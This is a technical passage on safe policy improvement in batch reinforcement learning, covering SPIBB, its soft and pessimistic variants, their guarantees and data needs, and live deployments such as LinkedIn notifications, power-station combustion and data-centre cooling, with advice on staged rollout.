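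Laroche and colleagues also applied the rule to a deep Q-network for steering a simulated helicopter. They trained it 300 times on datasets of 10,000 to 30,000 transitions. No two continuous states are alike, so they counted nearby records, weighted by distance. The ordinary network was worse than the baseline on average, and its worst tenth of runs had the lowest possible score. With a threshold of 8 or more, the modified network beat the baseline both on average and in its worst tenth. The theorem does not cover these approximate counts.

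### Softer limits and estimated baselines

Copying the baseline exactly also preserves its poor choices. A looser version of SPIBB lets the policy take a rarely recorded action less often than the baseline does, but not more often. This version has no proven guarantee, but it usually did better than the strict one in Laroche and colleagues' experiments. One reason is that when a reasonable baseline rarely takes an action, the action is often bad. When a random policy collected the data instead, the strict version did slightly better.

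Another version, Soft-SPIBB, allows small changes to any action's probability. It multiplies each change by a measure of uncertainty in the action's value and limits the weighted total in each state. Nadjahi and colleagues published it in 2019 with a proof of safety, but *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations* (Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues, 2022) showed that the proof relies on a false assumption.

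The assumption is that uncertainty grows by at most a factor of about 1/γ from one step to the next. Suppose a state leads with equal probability to each of n other states, which can't be reached any other way. Each of them then has about 1/n as many records as the first state, so its uncertainty is about √n times as large. If γ is above 0.71, two next states are enough to violate the assumption. On random test problems, Scholl and colleagues found no combination of baseline and dataset that satisfied it for any γ above 0.6.

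They restored the guarantee by requiring that, in every state, the new policy's actions had recorded returns at least as high, on average, as the baseline's. The loss is then at most $\epsilon G_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ with probability 1 − δ, where ε is the limit on the weighted changes and $G_{\max}$ is the largest possible return. The requirement barely reduced performance. The proof assumes that the recorded returns for each state and action are independent, which is not strictly true when they come from overlapping parts of one long record.

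A more basic problem in hospitals is that nobody can write down the doctors' policy as a formula. The algorithm can estimate it from the records, but the estimate is least reliable where records are few, which is where SPIBB uses it most. Suppose doctors take a dangerous action in 1 per cent of cases, but it appears in one of the three records for some rare state. The estimated probability is then one third, so the new policy takes that action a third of the time in that state.

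Liu and colleagues saw this failure in a small test problem. With an estimated baseline, SPIBB found the optimal policy less often as the dataset grew, because more rare events appeared in it. Only very large datasets corrected the problem. *Decision-Point Guided Safe Policy Improvement* (Sharma, Benac and colleagues, 2024) reports a grid test in which SPIBB's worst results also deteriorated when it had to estimate the baseline.

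### What pessimism proves

SPIBB restricts the policy, while pessimistic learners usually lower the value estimates. Conservative Q-learning lowers them with a penalty during training. *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* (2026) describes both approaches as ways to steer a learner towards actions the data support.

If the penalties are large enough, the predicted value is a lower bound on the true value. Jiang and Xie express the predicted value minus the true value as an average of Bellman errors, which cannot be positive if no Q-value on the policy's path exceeds its exact target.

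A lower limit on the new policy's value does not by itself show that the policy beats the baseline. Let L(π) be a lower limit that holds for every policy considered, and let $\hat\pi$ be the policy with the highest limit. Then

$$J(\hat\pi) \ge L(\hat\pi) \ge L(\pi_b).$$

The loss compared with the baseline is therefore at most $J(\pi_b) - L(\pi_b)$, the gap between the baseline's value and its lower limit. Suppose the baseline is worth 40 but has a lower limit of 34 because some of the states it visits are rare. The learner will choose a policy whose lower limit is 36 over the baseline, even if that policy is worth only 36.

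Liu and colleagues' algorithm can make this mistake. It replaces the value of any rarely recorded state-action pair with zero, the lowest possible value when rewards are never negative. Liu and colleagues guarantee the learned policy's performance only relative to policies that the data cover well, and the baseline may not be one of them.

Suppose a hospital gives treatment A to 4,500 patients and treatment B to 500. Treatment A leads to 1,500 different conditions, each with three records and an outcome worth 10. Treatment B always leads to the same condition, worth 6. An algorithm that assigns a value of zero to any condition with fewer than ten records estimates A at 0 and recommends B for everyone. That policy is worth an average of 6 per patient, while the hospital's existing practice is worth 9.6. The algorithm ignores the 4,500 good outcomes after treatment A because they are spread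 over too many conditions. SPIBB would recommend A for everyone.

A user could prevent this error by comparing the predicted 6 with the hospital's average of 9.6. Pessimism guarantees a policy at least as good as the baseline if the user switches only when the new policy's lower limit exceeds the baseline's value, and if that limit is valid. The second condition is hard to meet in practice because users often tune the size of the penalty. In the one-state example, subtracting one standard error from each estimate still leaves a 73 per cent chance of a wrong switch, and subtracting two reduces it to 12 per cent.

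In Scholl and colleagues' experiments, the best penalty for one method varied from 0.05 on one problem to 2 on another, whereas SPIBB's best count thresholds were 10 and 7. Unlike a count, a penalty depends on the scale of the rewards. Methods that penalised values generally did best on average, while those that restricted the policy usually did better in the worst 1 per cent of runs, especially with little data.

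Sometimes no penalty works well. Sharma and colleagues describe a problem with ten actions, eight of which lead to very poor outcomes that are hard to detect from the data. The behaviour policy usually takes a mediocre action and takes the best one less often. Conservative Q-learning chooses the mediocre action if the penalty is large and the harmful ones if it is small. SPIBB was not consistently safe on this problem either.

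### How much data a useful guarantee needs

Scholl and colleagues calculated SPIBB's threshold for a small problem called Wet Chicken, in which a boat tries to stay close to a waterfall without going over. The problem has 25 states and five actions. The baseline policy has a value of 29.5, compared with 43.1 for the best policy and 20.7 for random action. To guarantee a loss of at most 8 with δ = 0.05 and γ = 0.95, the formula requires about 2.07 million records of an action in a state before the new policy can take that action more often than the baseline does. (They report 1.83 million, which corresponds to δ = 0.95.) A loss of 8 would leave the policy with a value of 21.5, only slightly above that of random action.

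They therefore left SPIBB out of their test of useful guarantees and compared the corrected soft method with DUIPI, a pessimistic method that estimates the variance of each Q-value. The table shows the average true value in the worst 1 per cent of 10,000 runs. It includes the soft method with two measures of uncertainty, one based only on counts and one that also uses the variance of the returns.

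| Records | Soft method, counts only | Soft method, with variance | DUIPI | DUIPI's lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 29.6 | 29.6 | 29.7 | 25.2 |
| 100,000 | 30.4 | 30.9 | 30.1 | 29.5 |
| 500,000 | 31.4 | 33.7 | 37.7 | 37.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 32.1 | 35.4 | 38.0 | 37.6 |

The guaranteed value for the soft method was 21.5 at every size. DUIPI's limits became much more useful, but they depend on approximate variances and assume normally distributed errors. None of the limits failed in any run, so they were probably looser than necessary.

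*Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* gives a tighter bound from 2023, which would reduce SPIBB's threshold for Wet Chicken to roughly 870,000. The paper's own method reduces the data needed by more, because it pools records that share an unknown probability. If a robot is equally likely to slip on each of 40 squares and has 50 records from each, it can use all 2,000 to estimate that probability. The paper reports reductions of several orders of magnitude, but the user has to know in advance which probabilities are equal.

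The same work removes actions that cannot be optimal for any values of the unknown probabilities. If the courier could scrap a worn van for 15, the method could reject that option without any records, because driving the van forever is worth 20.

*Deep SPI* (2025) argues that the standard approach is unsuitable for large problems because its bounds must hold for every state and action at once. High-confidence policy improvement avoids this requirement, and a few hundred episodes were enough on Mountain Car. But Laroche and colleagues point out that the amount of data it needs can grow exponentially with the length of the task.

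Most users of SPIBB set the threshold by hand. Scholl and colleagues used 7 in their performance tests on Wet Chicken. At that threshold, the theorem's bound on the loss is about 4,300 before any predicted gain is subtracted, although no return in this problem can exceed 80. The good results at such thresholds are evidence for the rule, but the theorem does not explain them.

### Changing only a few decisions

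A cautious algorithm may never recommend a change. The fleet's records contain no case of a worn van being serviced, so without new records SPIBB would never recommend it to the courier, even if servicing is free.

Sharma and colleagues narrow the problem to a few decisions where the evidence is strong, which they call decision points. In each state, their algorithm considers an action only if the data contain at least N records of it and its average recorded return is no lower than the state's overall average. If no action qualifies, the algorithm leaves the decision to whoever normally makes it. It does not need a formula for the doctors' policy because the doctors still make those decisions themselves.

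This method would handle the hospital's 1,500 conditions correctly. It would judge treatment A by its 4,500 recorded outcomes, however many different conditions followed. With a finite number of states, its guarantee limits the loss to

$$\frac{V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\ln\frac{C(N)}{\delta}},$$

where C(N) is the number of state-action pairs with at least N records. Adding rarely visited states does not weaken this bound. If only ten pairs qualified in Wet Chicken, a permitted loss of 8 would require about 210,000 records of each. That is a tenth of SPIBB's threshold, but still a lot.

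On records of intensive-care patients with low blood pressure, the algorithm deferred to the doctors more than 95 per cent of the time. It was the only method tested whose estimated value was higher than the doctors'. A doctor could review its few recommendations much faster than a complete policy. However, this value is an off-policy estimate, and the threshold was only 50 nearby records. At δ = 0.05, the guarantee for continuous states would permit a loss larger than the whole range of values if γ were above 0.83.

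### Unsafe baselines and changing systems

Falling back on the baseline is safe only if the baseline itself is safe. Galesloot and colleagues address this by combining SPIBB with their shield. They use the counts to compute a range for each transition probability, and judge the worst case from these ranges. In most of their tests on four problems, the combination prevented unsafe policies and improved both average and worst-case returns, particularly with little data. The user must specify which states are unsafe and which transitions are possible. The ranges can also be wide when there are few records. For example, if an error probability of 0.05 is shared among 500 transitions, 50 records determine a probability only to within 0.31, and 5,000 determine it to within 0.03.

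None of these methods can detect an unrecorded cause by counting. For the hospital that did not record how ill its patients were, SPIBB with any threshold below 500 would give the same harmful advice as fitted Q-iteration, which is to treat nobody.

The guarantees also assume that the system stays the same. Thomas and colleagues mention that companies often retrain their advertising policies every day because users' behaviour changes. A strict test can make this problem worse because it needs more data. A business that collects 100 episodes a month needs nine months to collect 900, and by then the oldest episodes may describe different customers. Thomas and colleagues argue that the t-test's false assumption may then matter less than the assumption that nothing has changed. A less strict test on recent records could be more reliable than a strict one on old records, though neither would have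 an exact guarantee. The user would still have to monitor the new policy's returns and be ready to return to the baseline.

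## What happened when batch-learned policies were put to use

The most direct test of a new policy is to randomly assign each person or machine in the real system to either the new policy or the baseline. The ventilator and sepsis studies did not do this, and Thomas and colleagues tested their advertising policies only in simulation. The live tests below come closer, though some fall well short. Most used descendants of fitted Q-iteration with neural networks for the regression, and none used least-squares policy iteration.

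### A fractions game

*Offline Policy Evaluation Across Representations with Applications to Educational Games* (Mandel, Liu and colleagues, 2014) tested learned policies in Refraction, an online puzzle game about fractions. Many children quit early, so the researchers looked for the order of concepts that would keep them playing. Their data came from about 11,300 players who had received the concepts in random order. They compared policies from several methods, and the best one used a model of the player's hidden state, not fitted Q-iteration.

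The game suited importance sampling because each player faced only six choices. Rules about which concepts must come first left 560 possible fixed orders, so on average at most about 20 recorded players had followed each one. Mandel and colleagues estimated the values of about two dozen learned policies, using data from time periods held back from training. They then ran four policies at the same time, with 500 players each.

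Players completed 0.38 more concepts on average under the best adaptive policy than under random ordering, a gain of 32 per cent. Neither the best fixed order nor the game designers' own order significantly beat random ordering. The reward counted concepts completed because too many players quit for the researchers to measure what they had learned.

All the live results fell within the 95 per cent intervals from importance sampling. Mandel and colleagues call this unsurprising, since the estimator is unbiased. But selecting the highest of two dozen estimates introduces bias. The intervals were also wide, so a live result could have fallen within them even if the estimate had been fairly far too high.

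### Notifications at LinkedIn

*Offline Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Notifications* (Yuan, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2022) describes a learned policy for deciding when LinkedIn should send messages that can wait, such as news of a colleague's work anniversary. Every few hours, the policy either sends the top message in a user's queue or holds it back. The baseline used a model that predicted how much a message would raise the chance of a visit, and a threshold that staff tuned in live tests.

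The researchers collected records from a small share of users for one week, while the system followed the baseline but sometimes chose an action at random. Every action therefore had a known chance of being chosen, unlike in hospital records. The researchers then trained Double DQN policies on these records.

In a simulation of the system, Yuan and colleagues trained 128 such policies with different settings on the same data. Only 38 earned more than the policy that had produced the data, even though that policy used some of its actions to explore. A policy picked at random from the 128 would therefore have had a 70 per cent chance of being no improvement. For the real system, they screened the candidates with a form of importance sampling that groups similar states and compares how often each group occurs under the candidate and under the policy that produced the data.

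LinkedIn then tested the winning policy against the baseline for a week on a share of users. Visits rose by 0.30 per cent, notifications fell by 3.49 per cent, and users unfollowed notifications 4.37 per cent less often. LinkedIn then released the policy to everyone.

The same algorithm failed in another part of the company. *Multi-objective Optimization of Notifications Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) covers a system that also handles urgent notifications, which it must either send at once or drop. The researchers again used a week of partly random data, but the reward combined visits, predicted clicks and a penalty for each notification sent. They tested Double DQN with and without the penalty of conservative Q-learning (CQL), each against a tuned baseline:

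| Measure | Double DQN | Double DQN with CQL |
|---|---|---|
| Visits | No significant change | +0.24% |
| People active in a given week | −0.69% | +0.18% |
| Notifications sent | +7.72% | −1.73% |
| Click-through rate | −7.79% | +2.26% |

Plain Double DQN sent more notifications, but fewer people visited LinkedIn each week. This loss of weekly users was almost four times as large as the gain from the version with CQL, which LinkedIn then released to all users. The two studies used different rewards, baselines and kinds of notification, so it is hard to tell why plain Double DQN worked in only one of them. Still, the first result could not have replaced the second test.

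### Offline estimates beside live results

The game and the second LinkedIn system allow a comparison between what researchers expected and what they measured.

| Policy | Offline estimate | Live result |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive order in Refraction | Clearly the best of about two dozen | 32% more concepts completed than with random order, inside the predicted interval |
| Notifications, Double DQN with CQL | Key measures up by more than 10% for most policies, with 5% to 25% more notifications | Visits +0.24%, click-through rate +2.26%, notifications −1.73% |
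| Notifications, plain Double DQN | Worse than with CQL on every measure | Worse than with CQL, and worse than the baseline on weekly users and click-through rate |
| Notifications, reward based on predicted visits instead of observed ones | More visits in most comparisons at a similar volume | Visits +0.35%, notifications −1.44% |

The gap between 10 per cent and 0.24 per cent exaggerates the shortfall, because the live figure counts all visits to the site, including the many that had nothing to do with notifications. Click-through rate is a fairer comparison because those visits don't dilute it, and it still rose much less than the offline figures suggested. But the offline figures describe a group of policies, and the one that went live may have been among the more cautious.

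The researchers compared estimates with live results for six policies, and the estimates were systematically too high. They attribute this to their estimator, which weights each reward only by how likely the new policy was to take the latest action, and so assumes that users are in the same state as under the old policy. A policy that sends more notifications may leave users more tired of them by the time the next one arrives, and the weights don't account for this.

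The estimates still ranked the six policies fairly well. Their squared correlation with the live results was 0.94 for the number of notifications and 0.68 for weekly users. But with only six policies, a squared correlation of 0.68 is compatible with a true correlation from about 0.04 to 0.98. And if all the estimates are too high by an unknown amount, a good ranking cannot show whether the best policy beats the baseline. The paper leaves the values off the axes of its graphs to protect sensitive information, so outsiders cannot work out that amount.

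### Power stations and server rooms

Industrial tests have mostly compared a machine's performance before and after a change of policy. *DeepThermal* (Zhan, Xu and colleagues, 2021) used one to two years of records to improve combustion in coal-fired power stations. Its algorithm learns a simulator from the records, then trains Q-functions on a mixture of real and simulated transitions. It leaves out simulated ones where the simulator seems unreliable and lowers the reward where there are few records. A separate Q-function estimates the penalty for breaking safety limits, such as those on pressure and temperature.

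A screen displayed the policy's recommendations, and human operators made the adjustments. In tests of 60 to 90 minutes at the Nanning power station, combustion efficiency rose by at most 0.52, 0.31 and 0.48 per cent at three levels of output. Zhan and colleagues estimate that a gain of half a per cent saves a large generating unit over 4,000 tons of coal a year.

But those are the highest readings of each test compared with its starting value, and the highest reading is likely to be high partly by chance. If efficiency didn't change at all, but twelve five-minute averages fluctuated independently with a standard deviation of 0.15 points, the highest would be about 0.24 points above the true level on average. Other signs of better combustion also appeared, such as less unburnt carbon in the ash, so the improvement was probably real. Its size is less certain, and some of it may have come from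 operators paying closer attention during a test.

In a more recent trial, a policy learned from 15 to 20 months of records directly controlled the air-cooling units of two server rooms in a working data centre. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) cites a 2025 report by Zhan and others of energy savings of 14 to 21 per cent. The algorithm fits a Q-function to bootstrapped targets, as fitted Q-iteration does, but it also trains a second network to choose the actions, with a penalty for departing from the recorded ones. The policy ran for more than 2,000 hours in total without exceeding the temperature limit.

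In one room, the units' energy use fell from 4.32 per cent of the servers' energy use to 3.40 per cent, a saving of 21 per cent. However, the first figure comes from a day in May and the second from a day in November. In another comparison, the learned policy ran for two weeks in June and the old controller ran for the next two weeks. Choosing each day's controller at random would have separated the policy's effect from the season's much better.

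The researchers also tried other algorithms on a small installation with 22 servers. Conservative Q-learning saved energy there but let the air get hotter than the limit, which was stricter than the one in the working data centre. The penalty that helped at LinkedIn lowers the values of unfamiliar actions but does not stop a policy from breaking a temperature limit.

Fitted Q-iteration has controlled real water heaters. *Reinforcement Learning Applied to an Electric Water Heater* (2015) reports a laboratory experiment and cites earlier work in which the algorithm cut the energy costs of a cluster of 100 heaters after 40 days of learning. *Using Reinforcement Learning for Demand Response of Domestic Hot Water Buffers* (2017) describes a real-life demonstration that used a model of hot-water use to generate the training transitions. A controller that keeps learning while it runs can correct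 its overestimates of action values, so its success is weaker evidence that policies trained once on fixed data will work.

### Which results become public

These cases probably make batch-learned policies look more successful than they are, because a company that tests a policy and finds no gain has little reason to publish the result. The failure of plain Double DQN became public in a paper about a method that worked, which used Double DQN for comparison.

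Leaving out disappointing tests also exaggerates the gains in the tests that are published. Suppose many companies test policies that truly raise visits by 0.1 per cent, each measuring the effect with a standard error of 0.1 percentage points, and publish only statistically significant improvements. About one test in six would qualify, and the published gains would average 0.25 per cent. Choosing which studies to publish by their estimated gains inflates those estimates, just as choosing actions by their estimated values does in the optimizer's curse.

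Most of the LinkedIn and industrial results also come from people who built the system or worked for its owner. Google reported in 2016 that recommendations from a neural network had cut its cooling energy by 40 per cent. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* notes that later researchers criticised this claim for lacking peer review and reproducibility. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo et al., 2022) describes live experiments by DeepMind and Google with the manufacturer Trane, which saved about 9 per cent at one site and 13 per cent at another. These smaller figures come from different buildings, so they do not refute the earlier one. A 2026 review, *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers*, concludes that evidence from deployment has not kept up with the algorithms.

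Education has more published disappointments. Rowe and Lester (2015) and Doroudi and colleagues (2019) found little benefit from reinforcement learning over a reasonable alternative. Both results concern reinforcement learning in general, so they may be weak evidence about learning from fixed data.

Policies reach a live test only after somebody has discarded worse-looking ones, so their success rate reflects screening as well as training. Screening sometimes favours imitation. In *Reinforcement Learning Tutor Better Supported Lower Performers in a Math Task* (2023), researchers used records from a first live experiment to look for a better teaching policy. A policy trained to imitate the recorded decisions did best in their offline estimates, so they used it in the second experiment. A good result from such a policy would be poor evidence that maximising a Q-function is safe.

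### Releasing a policy in stages

A user can limit the harm from a bad policy by giving it control gradually. At first, the policy receives live data and the system stores its recommendations, while the baseline still makes every decision. This can reveal missing or late measurements, values in the wrong units and recommendations outside the permitted range. It also shows how often the new policy disagrees with the baseline, and how often it recommends an action that is rare in the records.

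Silent running cannot show what those actions would lead to. A courier who ran the new policy silently for a year would see it recommend a service for every worn van, but would still not know what a service costs. The records may also not be complete enough for this stage. In *Dynamic Catalog Mailing Policies*, Simester, Sun and Tsitsiklis (2006) learned from a retailer's past data which customers should receive catalogues, then ran a large field test. They point out that many such retailers do not store complete records of whom they mailed, so their data includes the orders without a full record of the actions.

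The next stage gives the policy a small, randomly chosen share of real decisions. Random choice removes the bias from hidden causes, and the results include the effects of whatever the records left out. The share has to be large enough to detect the harm that matters. If half of a site's users are active in a given week, detecting a relative fall of 0.69 per cent with 80 per cent probability takes about 330,000 users in each group. Detecting a change of 0.18 per cent takes about 4.8 million, which is possible for LinkedIn but is more patients than a hospital has.

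Small trials are especially poor at detecting rare harms. If none of the first 1,000 patients suffers a serious injury, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,000, at 95 per cent confidence. A trial on a small share of users also misses effects that appear only when everyone uses the policy, such as the queue at the courier's garage. Short trials miss slow effects. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that they trained and tested within a single week, so they could not have seen whether users tired of the new timing after several months.

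The data centre's operator first let the policy control four units in each room, then six, and finally all ten or eleven. Starting with only some of the units protects the servers, because the others can make up for a mistake. For the same reason, the early steps may hide mistakes that would matter once the policy controls every unit.

At each step, the system should return to the baseline automatically if results fall below a preset limit. Frequent checks need a stricter limit than a single check. If a user tests for harm every day at the 5 per cent level and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days is 79 per cent. After repeated false alarms, the user may ignore a real alarm.

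Automatically returning to the baseline policy limits harm only if the harm can be detected quickly. A data centre can detect an overheated aisle within minutes, but a hospital that judges a policy by 90-day survival, and treats ten patients a day with it, will have treated 900 before it has full results for the first day's patients. The hospital could monitor blood pressure instead, but as Komorowski and colleagues pointed out, some treatments have improved such short-term measures while making survival worse. Returning to the baseline may also be difficult if doctors have stopped making the decision themselves.

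After full release, the user can keep a small random share of decisions on the baseline. If results fall in both groups, something in the system has probably changed. If they fall only under the new policy, it has lost its advantage, and the user should go back to the baseline while looking for the cause.
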